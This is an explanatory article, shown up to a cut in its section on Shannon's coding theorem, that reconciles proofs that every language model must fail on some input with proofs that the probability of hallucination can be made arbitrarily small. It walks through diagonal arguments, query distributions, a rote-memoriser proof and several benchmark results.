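# Hallucination in language models: proofs that some input must fail, and how often models fail on the questions people ask

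## Failing on some input and failing often

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. One kind of mistake they make is usually called "hallucination", which OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the research paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

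Since 2024, several groups have tried to settle mathematically whether language models can ever stop hallucinating, and their results appear to conflict. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model must fail on some input. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough correct training data can make the probability of failure arbitrarily low. Public accounts contradict each other. Illinois Tech's library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, tells students that hallucinations are inevitable even if they become rarer, and lists the paper by Kalai and colleagues among its references. OpenAI's post about that same paper lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can always abstain, that is, answer "I don't know".

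The theorems are consistent with each other. They seem to conflict because "wrong" has more than one meaning here, and because a model can fail on some input without failing often.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The proofs depend on almost nothing about how a model works inside. They treat a language model as a function h that takes any finite string s over a finite alphabet and returns a string h(s). There are infinitely many such inputs, since any string can be made longer. The only restriction is that h must be computable, meaning that some program can work out h(s) in a finite number of steps for every s. This definition covers both a frontier chatbot and a program that replies "no" to everything.

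Real chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one question about a birthday can get three different answers. Suzuki and colleagues leave out this randomness, partly because a model trying to avoid errors should give its best answer every time. Kalai and colleagues include it and measure the probability that the answer to each question is wrong. This choice makes little difference to the definitions.

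The ground truth is a rule F that gives the set F(s) of acceptable outputs for every input s. For "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", the set might contain "Au", "It's Au" and many longer sentences with the same meaning. In the formal sense, a model h hallucinates on s when its output h(s) is not in F(s). Xu and colleagues use a stricter version with exactly one correct output per input.

If F(s) were empty, every model would trivially fail on s, so the theorists require at least one acceptable output for each input. Even a question that can't be settled can meet this requirement. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, so neither "yes" nor "no" is an acceptable answer. But Suzuki and colleagues point out that "It can be neither proved nor disproved" is acceptable,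 and F can contain it.

Nobody can write down F for the whole of human language, so the theorems prove what holds for every possible F or for at least one F. A reader who doesn't notice which kind of claim a theorem makes will misread it.

### The formal sense is wider than the everyday one

Under the formal definition, any unacceptable output is a hallucination, whether or not it is a plausible falsehood, so gibberish and a correct list with an item missing both count. Xu and colleagues asked five models, among them versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. At length seven the full answer has 128 strings, and all five models failed. The researchers treat this as evidence of hallucination, though most people would call it an incomplete list.

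Kalai and colleagues' mathematics covers errors in general, including spelling mistakes, and they treat hallucinations as the special case of plausible falsehoods. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose restricting the term further, to outputs that imply a false picture of the world. By their definition, a program that browses the web hallucinates if it claims to have clicked a button that isn't on the page, but not if it sees the page correctly and chooses a poor action, which they count as bad planning.

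They also show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on who is judging. For example, a model might be given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering may call it true. The formal definition allows either view, because the passage is part of the input string and whoever defines F must choose whether to treat it as authoritative. A fixed set of answers works less well when the truth depends on what has happened so far, as when a program moving through a simulated house can see an object only if it picked up a lamp earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the fixed set as a special case of a more general scheme.

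Unacceptable outputs are a broader category than plausible falsehoods, and this difference matters more for theorems proving that a model must sometimes fail than for theorems proving that it rarely fails. If a model rarely gives any unacceptable output, it rarely gives plausible falsehoods, since those are unacceptable too. But a proof that a model must sometimes give an unacceptable output doesn't show that it must sometimes give a plausible falsehood, because the failure could be a truncated list or a refusal.

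Whether a refusal counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response in their analysis of factual questions. The definition that Xu and colleagues use allows only one correct output per input, so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless the ground truth prescribes it. Yet they also remark that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which is true only if refusals don't count as hallucinations.

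### From failing inputs to a failure rate

Nothing so far concerns how often anyone asks the questions that a model gets wrong. For that the theory needs a query distribution, written μ, which assigns each possible input the probability that a user asks it. The hallucination probability of a model is then the probability that its output is unacceptable when μ supplies the input:

HP(h; F, μ) = Pr[h(S) ∉ F(S)], where S is a random input drawn from μ.

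It is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model fails. Suzuki and colleagues note that only the name is new. Learning theory calls this quantity the 0-1 risk, because each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, and textbooks such as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) call it the "true error" of a prediction rule.

Suppose users ask only four questions, with probabilities 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. A model that fails only on the most popular question has a hallucination probability of 60%. A model that fails on the other three has a hallucination probability of 40%, so it makes fewer errors in use even though it fails on more questions.

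The hallucination probability depends on F as much as on μ. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 26% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. If abstaining is acceptable, the estimated hallucination probabilities are 26% and 75%, and the newer model is far better. If abstaining is unacceptable, they are 78% and 76%, and the older model is slightly better.

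### Four claims

With these definitions, we can separate four claims that people often confuse. In the table, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". A is a training algorithm, T is a set of m training examples, and A(T) is the model that A produces from T. The examples in T are correct, and their inputs come from the same distribution μ as the users' questions. C is some class of models, ε is a fixed number such as 5%, and E is an average over the possible training sets.

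| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Some input fails | ∃F ∀h ∃s: h(s) ∉ F(s) | There is a ground truth for which every model fails on at least one input. |
| Infinitely many inputs fail | ∃F ∀h ∀n ∃s: length(s) > n and h(s) ∉ F(s) | There is a ground truth for which every model fails on inputs beyond any length one cares to name, and so on infinitely many. |
| A given share of queries fails | For a given F and μ, ∀h in C: HP(h; F, μ) ≥ ε | With this ground truth and these users, every model in the class fails with probability at least ε. |
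| Every algorithm fails somewhere | ∀A ∀m ∃F ∃μ: E[HP(A(T); F, μ)] ≥ ε | For every training algorithm and every amount of data, some ground truth and some query distribution make the resulting model fail with probability at least ε on average. |

The difficulty of proving that some input must fail depends on the order of the quantifiers. In the order ∃F ∀h ∃s, a single ground truth F must make every model h fail on some input s, and proving that takes a real argument. If the first two quantifiers are swapped to give ∀h ∃F ∃s, the proof is almost trivial, because the ground truth can be chosen to make any given model's reply to "hello" unacceptable.

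Xu and colleagues define a model as "hallucinating" if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input. A model with one wrong answer among infinitely many right ones meets that definition. They anticipate the objection that one failing input could be negligible, and respond by proving that there are infinitely many. Both results establish that failing inputs exist, but neither includes a probability distribution μ over inputs, so no error rate follows from either.

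The no-free-lunch theorem, learning theory's version of the claim that every algorithm fails somewhere, does give a failure rate. Lecture slides by Ben-David (2024) put this rate at the level of a random coin toss, even when the rule to be learned is perfectly predictable. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a formal version of the theorem that a computer can check. The result is less damaging to machine learning than it sounds, because the bad case is chosen after the algorithm and the amount of data are fixed.

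If the algorithm will get m examples, an adversary can choose a μ that spreads its probability evenly over 2m inputs, so that the training data cover at most half of them, and an F with no pattern that would help with the rest. But if that μ stays fixed while the amount of data grows, the examples eventually cover nearly all of the 2m inputs, and an algorithm that merely stores the answers will do well. So any amount of data is too small for some distribution, even though each distribution has some amount of data that suffices. These statements are compatible because the distribution is chosen after the amount of data in the first case and before it in the second.

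In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object that the standard theory of learning lets the worst-case distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source of the data stays the same while the developer collects more. Their objection applies here too, because users don't rewrite their questions each time a company enlarges its training set, though they do change them for other reasons.

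### Infinitely many failures, one in a million

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each number i comes up with probability (1/2)^i, so 1 has probability one half, 2 has one quarter and 3 has one eighth. These probabilities add up to 1. A model that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, but the probability that one of them comes up is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

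Suppose we number all the possible inputs to a language model, and users enter them with these probabilities. A model that answers only the first twenty correctly fails on infinitely many inputs, but someone who asks it a thousand questions a day will wait almost three years, on average, for a wrong answer.

Suzuki and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain how their positive result can coexist with the negative ones. The reasoning also works without the halving. For any distribution μ and any chosen probability above zero, one can list the inputs in some order and go far enough down the list that the infinitely many remaining inputs have a smaller total probability than the one chosen.

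But an infinite set of inputs can also have a high total probability. Under the same probabilities, the odd-numbered inputs add up to two thirds. And a model that fails only on input number 1 is wrong half the time. So we can't tell whether the hallucination probability is high or low from the number of failing inputs, even if that number is infinite.

How often a user sees errors depends on that probability, measured over the questions the user asks and the answers the user would accept. The two groups of theorists give opposite practical advice, although their mathematical results are consistent. Xu and colleagues say it follows directly from their theorems that no one should leave safety-critical decisions to a language model without outside checks. Suzuki and colleagues reply that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not any inevitability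 of this kind. They disagree about which of the four claims bears on the errors users see, and whether anyone can prove that claim for real models and questions.

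## The proofs that some input must fail, and where the failures lie

The theorems of Xu and colleagues use a method that Georg Cantor published in the early 1890s to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Cantor took a list and built a new item that differs from the first item in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so the new item can't be on the list. In the proofs about hallucination, the list contains language models, and the new item is a ground truth that none of them matches.

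### A ground truth that contradicts a list of models

The construction needs a list of inputs and a list of models. The inputs can be listed from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length. The models must form a computably enumerable set, which means that some program can print them one after another so that every model in the set eventually appears. Xu and colleagues argue that all existing language models fit inside one such set because each runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

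Outputs are strings, but we can replace each string by its number in the list of strings. The first three models might then answer the first three inputs like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 3 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **2** | 10 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 3 | **9** |
| Ground truth for Theorem 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Ground truth for Theorem 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

The ground truth for Theorem 1 is each bold number on the diagonal plus 1. Model 1 answers 4 to input 1, so the correct answer is 5. Model 2 answers 2 to input 2, so the correct answer is 3. Because the same rule applies to every model on the infinite list, each one gets at least one input wrong. In this corner of the table each model gets exactly one wrong, and Theorem 1 guarantees only one error per model.

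More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues list every stage of a model's training as a separate entry: the untrained model, the model after one example, after two, and so on. The models learn from examples of a ground truth that depends on their answers, but the numbering keeps the construction from being circular. If the examples arrive in the order of the input list, a stage trained on j examples always comes after place j, so the answers it learned from are already fixed when the construction reaches it.

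The resulting ground truth is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to input i by running the i-th model and changing its reply. But that program can't be on the list. If the list holds every polynomial-time model, then no polynomial-time program computes this ground truth, though a slower one does.

### Every input from some point on

In Theorem 2, the correct answer to input i must differ from the answers of all the first i models, not just the i-th. In the table, the correct answer is one more than the largest number those models give. For input 2, model 1 answers 3 and model 2 answers 2, so the correct answer is 4. Model 1 is wrong on all three inputs, and model 2 is right only on input 1. Model 3 must fail from input 3 onwards, and it also happens to fail on input 2.

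In general, the k-th model fails on the k-th input and every input after it, so it can be right on at most the first k − 1 inputs. Xu and colleagues state the theorem as failure on "infinitely many inputs", the version people usually quote, but the proof shows something stronger, which is failure on all but finitely many inputs. A model that fails only on the even-numbered inputs fails infinitely often but is also right infinitely often, and no model on the list can do that well against the ground truth of Theorem 2.

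Still, the theorem does not limit how many right answers a model can give. A model that gives a million right answers just has to come after the millionth place in the list. For any finite collection of questions, some model further down the list answers all of them correctly, for instance by looking up stored answers. The theorem is therefore consistent with the proof by Suzuki and colleagues that the probability of failure can be made arbitrarily small.

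*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) mixes up the two versions. It concludes from its own version of Theorem 2 that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but its proof doesn't establish even infinitely many failures. The proof chooses which model to contradict at input k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. This is the same diagonal argument as in Theorem 1, and it guarantees only one failure per model. Contradicting the models in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on would easily repair the proof, because each model would be contradicted infinitely often. But a model could still be right on every input where the proof contradicts a different model, so the repaired proof wouldn't show that each model fails on all but finitely many inputs.

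### Whether the ground truth comes before the model

Theorems 1 and 2 cover sets of models that a program can list, but no program can list exactly the computable models. If one could, the diagonal construction would yield a computable ground truth that differs from every model on the list. The program computing that ground truth would itself be on the list, so its output on some input would have to differ from its own output, which is impossible.

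In Theorem 3, Xu and colleagues state that for every computable model there is a ground truth on which the model fails on infinitely many inputs at every stage of its training. The ground truth is chosen after the model, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, so a different model might do perfectly well on it. This is the easier of the two orders of quantifiers, but it isn't quite trivial, because the model has to fail on the same ground truth at every stage of its training. The ground truth is chosen as if by an examiner who teaches the model the correct answers so far, asks the next question, and then marks whatever it replies as wrong.

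Theorem 4 in the paper gives a concrete case, putting items in order. Once the model has learned how the earlier items compare, the examiner asks whether one new item comes before another. If the model answers yes, the examiner places the first item after the second, and if it answers no, before the second. The researchers also tested five models on ordering binary numbers in a disguised notation, and all five failed. This test doesn't seem to be a case of the theorem, though, because the theorem concerns an order designed against a particular model, while a very short program can compute numerical order.

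Theorem 8 of Suzuki and colleagues shows that a single ground truth can make every computable model fail, though that ground truth is not itself computable. Every program is a finite string, so the computable models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though no program can print that list. The correct answer to input i is then defined as the first string that none of the first i models gives for that input. Here too, the theorem states only that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the proof shows that the k-th model fails on every input from the k-th onwards.

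However, this ground truth can't be computable. If some program computed it, that program would be one of the models, say the k-th, and would be right on every input. But the k-th model is wrong from input k onwards.

| Result | Which models fail | When the ground truth is chosen | Is the ground truth computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems 1 and 2 | Every model in a set that a program can list | After the set, before any single model | Yes |
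| Theorem 3 | One model, at every stage of training | After the model | Yes |
| Theorem 8 | Every computable model | Before the model | No |

The halting problem is a well-known example of a ground truth that no program can compute. It asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that any model asked to answer 1 for "halts" and 0 for "doesn't halt" must fail on infinitely many questions. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could add a table of the right answers to those questions, and the patched model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument is simple and uses questions that a programmer might ask. But the failures need not cover every question, since a model that always answers "halts" is right about infinitely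 many programs. The argument also depends on forcing the model to choose 1 or 0, and a model could avoid all these failures if "I don't know" were acceptable.

### Ground truths that a model can learn without error

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result that gets much less attention (Theorem E3). If a program can list a set of computable ground truths, then there is a model that, given suitable examples, eventually makes no errors on any input, whichever ground truth in the set is the real one.

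Suzuki and colleagues trace this kind of learning to Mark Gold's 1967 work. The standard method is to use the first candidate ground truth on a list that agrees with every example so far. If the real one is fifth, four well-chosen examples are enough, one to rule out each candidate ahead of it. After that, every answer is correct, even to questions that never came up in training. The learner gets no signal that it has found the right candidate, and the theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

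A companion result, Theorem E2, is the converse. It states that the ground truths any one model can learn perfectly all fit inside some set that a program can list. Together, the two theorems show that one model can learn a whole collection of ground truths without error if and only if the collection fits inside such a set.

It is hard to say which case human language falls into. If we knew that its ground truth was computable in polynomial time, Theorem E3 would apply and a model could in principle stop making errors altogether. Suzuki and colleagues do not assume this, because nobody can guarantee that the ground truth is computable at all. They therefore don't accept learning from a list as a reply to the impossibility theorems, and their own positive theorem does not rely on it.

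Xu and colleagues tested five models on a task that should be learnable, returning the character at a given position in a string. They showed each model five examples with 16-character strings, then gave it strings of up to 1,024 characters. All five could return the first character, but none passed when asked for the fifth character in strings of 256 characters or more. The researchers call this surprising and suggest that the training data contained too little counting or that the models hadn't reached their theoretical limits. Because the task should be learnable, the impossibility theorems don't explain these failures.

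### What the theorems leave out

None of these proofs uses a query distribution. In Theorem 2, whoever builds the ground truth chooses the order in which the models are listed. If a finished chatbot is listed first, the construction gives a ground truth on which it fails on every input, so its hallucination probability is 100% whatever people ask. If the same chatbot is listed billionth, it may be right on the first 999,999,999 inputs, which could include nearly everything anyone asks. Both ground truths satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't determine the error rate.

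The proof's relevance also depends on whether anyone would care about a ground truth of this kind. Xu and colleagues reason that hallucination must be inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. When the list in Theorem 2 includes every polynomial-time model, it includes one that replies "yes" to everything and another that replies "no" to everything. Beyond the later of their two places in the list, neither "yes" nor "no" is ever the correct answer, so all but finitely many yes-or-no questions have some third answer. The list also includes a model that adds whole numbers, so under this ground truth ordinary addition gives the correct answer to only finitely many sums.

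A short program can add any two whole numbers, so it isn't true that every model fails on all but finitely many questions in human language. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, models couldn't all fail that often, because a model that always says yes and a model that always says no can't both be wrong about the same question. But human language also includes questions about whether programs halt, and a model that has to answer all of them will still fail on infinitely many.

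According to the paper, Theorem 3 doesn't apply to a model that uses a search engine or a database, because such a model learns about the ground truth from something besides training examples. Theorem 8 still applies to a model with a fixed database, because the two together are still a program, so the model also fails on the ground truth of Suzuki and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues separate their question from the question of error rates. In Appendix G, they set out two statements. The first is that no algorithm running in a reasonable time can find, with high confidence, a model whose error rate is below a chosen level for every ground truth and every distribution of inputs. The second is that no set of models that a program can list is free of hallucination for every ground truth. Their theorems concern the second, which they consider more relevant to whether anyone can eliminate hallucination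 completely. They list quantifying the risk of hallucination on real problems as an open problem and suggest that probabilistic methods could help.

The appendix also has an example of a model that makes many mistakes and still counts as free of hallucination. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for all but finitely many inputs, and the model answers 0 unless it has seen an example with a different answer for that input. There could be a million exceptions, and the model will get each one wrong until it sees the right answer. But once it has seen them all it makes no more errors, so by the paper's definition it doesn't hallucinate.

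### A list of 128 strings

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models to list every string of a's and b's of a given length, and told them not to reply with a script. The test is now mainly of historical interest. A model passed if any one of three attempts contained all the right strings and no wrong ones, with repeats allowed. Llama 2 passed up to length two, Llama 3 up to length three, GPT-3.5 up to length five and two versions of GPT-4 up to length six. None passed at length seven, which has 128 strings.

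The theory can't predict failure at length seven, or at any other particular length. It shows that a model limited to polynomial time must fail once the length n is large enough, because writing a list of 2^n strings takes exponential time. But that length could be very large. A limit of n^10 steps, for example, is above 2^n for every length from 2 to 58. A polynomial-time program can also store the answers for length seven, or for any finite number of lengths.

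In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the same task to argue that language models can't carry out computations beyond a certain complexity. They compare the work the task requires with the work a model does to process its prompt. By their measurement, a small Llama model performs about 109 billion arithmetic operations on a prompt of 17 tokens (words or pieces of words). The list of all strings of length seven is 896 characters long, which leaves over 120 million operations for each character. The number of strings doesn't pass 109 billion until length 37. Their comparison also understates what a model can do, because the model does more computation for every token it writes.

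Some details of the original results are also evidence against computing time as the explanation. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the models failed on answers so much shorter than the text they could handle at once. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't list the 128 strings of length seven made from a and b, but it listed all 243 strings of length five made from a, b and c. It then failed on the same task with x, y and z, which needs the same amount of computing.

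Later models got further on a similar task. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PEA*, asked three OpenAI models to list every combination of values for several variables, with each value drawn from a small pool of random three-character strings. They measured the share of the full list that each model produced, averaged over three trials.

| Combinations in the full list | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
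|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 625 | 100% | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| 1,024 | 57.8% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| 3,125 | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

All three models completed a list that was twice as long as the one every model failed in the earlier test and had longer items. The scoring was slightly more lenient, since it measured omissions but not incorrect additions. Coverage fell on longer lists, but o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, did worse on those than GPT-4o. One wouldn't expect that if the obstacle were a shortage of computation.

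A more ordinary explanation is that models lose track of where they are in a task. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) attributes missing and repeated items partly to the lack of a fixed order to work through, and argues that unlimited length wouldn't fix this. Working step by step seems to help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models that had to look up and add a series of numbers could handle far more of them in one turn when they wrote out their reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-5 had to put lists in date order. With little or no reasoning, it made more mistakes as the lists grew, but at medium or high reasoning effort it got every list exactly right at every length tested.

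The lowest scores in the table have another cause. Where coverage was below 10%, Wang and colleagues found that the models had given instructions for generating the list, typically Python code, instead of writing it out. These answers were scored as leaving out nearly every item, although running a correct program would produce the whole list.

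## The proof that the probability of failure can be made arbitrarily small

Suzuki and colleagues wrote their reply because many readers take the impossibility theorems as a judgment about real chatbots. In slides for a May 2025 talk, they give a *Nature* news article and a Wikipedia entry as examples. In the impossibility theorems, an adversary picks the ground truth, so the reply needs a result that holds for every ground truth. Their result, Theorem 21, also holds for every query distribution, but they can choose the training algorithm and set conditions on the training data. They choose an algorithm that only looks up stored answers.

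### What the training data must be like

Each training example is a query paired with an answer. Theorem 21 assumes that the queries are drawn independently from μ, the same distribution that later produces the users' queries, and that every answer is acceptable. The paper calls such data "qualified". If 9% of users ask for the capital of Australia, then about 9% of the training queries ask for it too, and none of their answers is Sydney. The wording of the answer may vary between examples, as long as F accepts each version.

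Suzuki and colleagues admit that error-free data is a strong assumption. They say the argument essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each query is acceptable, though they don't work this out. The algorithm would need a small change, because it keeps the latest answer it has seen for each query, so a mistake late in the data could replace a correct answer. A version that counts the answers and returns the most common one would recover from occasional mistakes. But if the most common answer in the data is a popular misconception, more data makes that version more likely to return the misconception.

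The other condition is that the training data match the inputs the model receives in use. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that better data can largely remove hallucinations while this condition holds, but denies that anyone can guarantee it in an open world.

### Two guarantees

Training data is random, so even a good algorithm can be unlucky. All the examples might happen to contain the same query, for instance. The guarantee therefore has two tolerances. The first, ε_H, is the hallucination probability that the developer wants to stay below. The second, ε_T, is the acceptable probability of an unlucky training set. With at least m̄ examples, the algorithm A must satisfy

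Pr[HP(A(T); F, μ) < ε_H] ≥ 1 − ε_T for every ground truth F,

where the probability is over the random training set T. With ε_H at 1% and ε_T at 5%, at least 95% of training sets must give a model that fails on fewer than 1% of queries. Hallucinations are statistically negligible if some m̄ achieves this for every choice of the two tolerances, however small.

Theorem 21 gives this guarantee in two versions, which differ in what m̄ may depend on.

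| Guarantee | Order of the choices | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Given a bound on query length: ∃m̄ ∀μ within the bound ∀F | A sufficient amount of data, before collecting any |
| Non-uniform | ∀μ ∃m̄ ∀F | That some finite amount is sufficient |

For each length n, the bound on query length gives a minimum share of queries that have at most n characters. This minimum must approach 100% as n grows. For a given target, the developer needs to know it for only one length. To get the probability of hallucination below 1%, for example, it's enough to know a length that no more than 0.5% of queries exceed. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the queries' grammar or subject matter, or even which language they are written in.

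The non-uniform guarantee follows from the uniform one because every distribution satisfies the bound given by its own curve of query lengths. So a sufficient m̄ exists for every distribution, but a developer who doesn't know the curve can't calculate m̄.

Suzuki and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to prove that, without the length bound, no algorithm has a data size that works for every distribution. If queries can be arbitrarily long, then for any given amount of data, an adversary can spread the probability over so many strings that the data isn't enough.

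A developer with only the non-uniform guarantee can still find out whether there is enough data by testing the model on new queries from μ. A model with a hallucination probability of 0.1% or more would answer 3,000 new queries all correctly less than one time in twenty. If the model fails the test, the developer can collect more examples and test again with new queries. The learner that works through a list of candidate ground truths has no comparable guarantee about how often it will be wrong at a given stage, because nobody has specified how often each question comes up.

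### The rote memoriser

The algorithm in the proof is a rote memoriser. During training, it stores each answer under its query. In use, it returns the stored answer if exactly that query appeared in training, and an empty string otherwise. Suzuki and colleagues present it as a device for the proof and state explicitly that nobody has to use it in practice.

The rote memoriser can't generalise at all. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that learns "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" and is then asked for 1*2. The rote memoriser wouldn't even reply "I don't know", an answer that Xu argues nobody would want from an intelligent machine.

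Given qualified data, the rote memoriser never hallucinates in the everyday sense of stating a plausible falsehood. It returns either an acceptable answer or nothing. The proof counts every empty reply as a failure, because an empty reply might not be acceptable under the ground truth. If empty replies were always acceptable, the hallucination probability would be zero before any training. The theorem therefore shows that, with enough data, the memoriser will seldom return an empty reply.

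### The proof in four steps

The proof allows the model to fail on two groups of queries, each with a total probability of at most ε_H/2, and then shows that the training data probably contains all the others.

1. **Give up on long queries.** Choose a length n such that queries longer than n have a total probability of at most ε_H/2. Assume that the memoriser fails on all of them.
2. **Give up on the rarest of the rest.** Only finitely many strings have n characters or fewer. Call their number k, and rank them from most to least probable. Go down the ranking to the first place j at which everything below has a total probability of less than ε_H/2. Assume that the memoriser fails on everything below place j.
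3. **Show that no remaining query is too rare.** Since j is the first such place, the string at place j and those below it have a total probability of at least ε_H/2. There are at most k of them, and the one at place j is the most probable, so its probability is at least ε_H/(2k). Every string above it is at least as probable.
4. **Add up the chances of missing one.** A query with probability p is absent from m independent examples with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any of the remaining queries is absent is at most k·e^(−mε_H/(2k)).

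This last quantity falls below ε_T once m exceeds (2k/ε_H)·ln(k/ε_T). For any such m, with probability at least 1 − ε_T, the memoriser has an acceptable answer to every query outside the two groups, and its hallucination probability is below ε_H. The amount of data required can be huge, because k grows exponentially with n.

The four steps don't depend on what the answers are, so a single m̄ works for every ground truth, including those that no program can compute. The algorithm also doesn't take the distribution μ as an input. The non-uniform guarantee relies on this, since the same program must work for every μ. Suzuki and colleagues describe the memoriser as storing only queries shorter than some length n, but the program they list stores every example, and n appears only in the analysis.

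The four questions with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% illustrate the proof. If the developer can accept a hallucination probability of 1%, they can give up on the rarest question. With 49 examples, the probability that the 9% question never appears is 0.91^49, just under 1%, and the two more popular questions are almost certain to appear. So 49 examples give a 99% chance of success. For a 99% chance of seeing all four questions, the developer would need 459 examples, most of them only to catch the rarest question. The proof avoids needing this extra data by giving up on rare questions.

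### A finite table is enough

A simpler fact that involves no learning underlies the theorem. For any query distribution and any ε > 0, some finite list of inputs has total probability greater than 1 − ε. A table that stores an acceptable answer to each input on that list therefore has a hallucination probability below ε.

This argument shows only that a good table exists. Theorem 21 shows that an algorithm that is given examples, but not F or μ, will probably build one.

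Even that step has a precedent in a textbook exercise. Gonen (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning Solution Manual*, proves that memorising works for any yes-or-no question whose inputs can be put in a list. The proof starts with N inputs that together have all but ε of the probability. If the rarest of them has probability η, the union bound shows that ln(N/ε_T)/η examples are enough. N and η depend on the distribution, so this is the non-uniform guarantee for two possible answers.

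Suzuki and colleagues extend the proof to open-ended queries, which have several acceptable answers, and derive a sufficient amount of data from query length alone. They also put the proof in the same framework as the diagonal argument, so both results can apply to a single model.

Bowen Xu raises a related objection to the original impossibility theorems. Real chatbots accept only inputs up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, a large enough training set would contain all of them, and a model could then avoid errors completely.

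### One ground truth for which both theorems hold

We can check the two theorems against each other in a single case. With the ground truth from Theorem 8, every computable model fails on some input. One such model is a table that holds the correct answers to the first k inputs and returns an empty string for all the others.

Suppose users submit input i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). Input 1 then has probability 1/2, input 2 has 1/6 and input 3 has 1/12. The first k probabilities add up to k/(k + 1), which leaves 1/(k + 1) for all later inputs. So a table with correct answers to the first 999,999 inputs has a hallucination probability of at most one in a million.

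The same table fails on infinitely many inputs. It is a finite program, so it appears on the list of computable models, say at place N. The ground truth differs from the N-th model's answer on input N and every later input. The table is correct on the first 999,999 inputs, so N must be at least a million. The inputs from N onwards have a total probability of exactly 1/N, so the table's hallucination probability is at least 1/N, which is above zero, and at most one in a million.

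Making the table ten times as large cuts the upper limit on the hallucination probability to about a tenth. The larger table is a different model, and it still fails on every input from some later point in the list onwards. So both theorems are true of every table in the sequence. As the tables grow, the hallucination probability gets arbitrarily close to zero, but each table still fails on infinitely many inputs.

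The table works because its size was chosen after the distribution was fixed, and the size needed depends on that distribution. With the halving probabilities of the earlier example, twenty stored answers would bring the probability of failure below one in a million. If users asked only about inputs from N onwards, the table with 999,999 answers would be wrong every time.

A lookup table is a fair way to represent language models for the ground truth of Theorem 8. Every computable model is right on only finitely many inputs there, so a table holding the answers to those inputs would do at least as well under any distribution. For most ground truths, using a table would be a serious limitation, because a better model could work out answers it hasn't stored. A short program for addition, for example, is right about infinitely many sums, and no finite table can match it.

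Each table of answers is finite, so a program containing it exists. But no program could produce the correct table for every k, because it would then be computing an uncomputable ground truth. Theorem 21 avoids this difficulty by assuming that the training data already contains acceptable answers, so the memoriser only has to store them. The theorem gives no method for finding those answers.

### The argument from Shannon

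Even if errors are very improbable, there can still be infinitely many of them. Suzuki and colleagues say that whether this matters depends on the domain, but they argue that engineers have long been content to ignore errors of this kind, as in Claude Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem.

The theorem concerns how far one can compress the output of a random source. The source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, which measures how unpredictable its symbols are. In a long message of m symbols, nearly all the probability belongs to about 2^(mH) of the possible messages. A designer can give each of these a code of slightly more than mH bits and give the rest no code. Any message without a code is lost, but the probability of drawing one approaches zero as the messages get longer.

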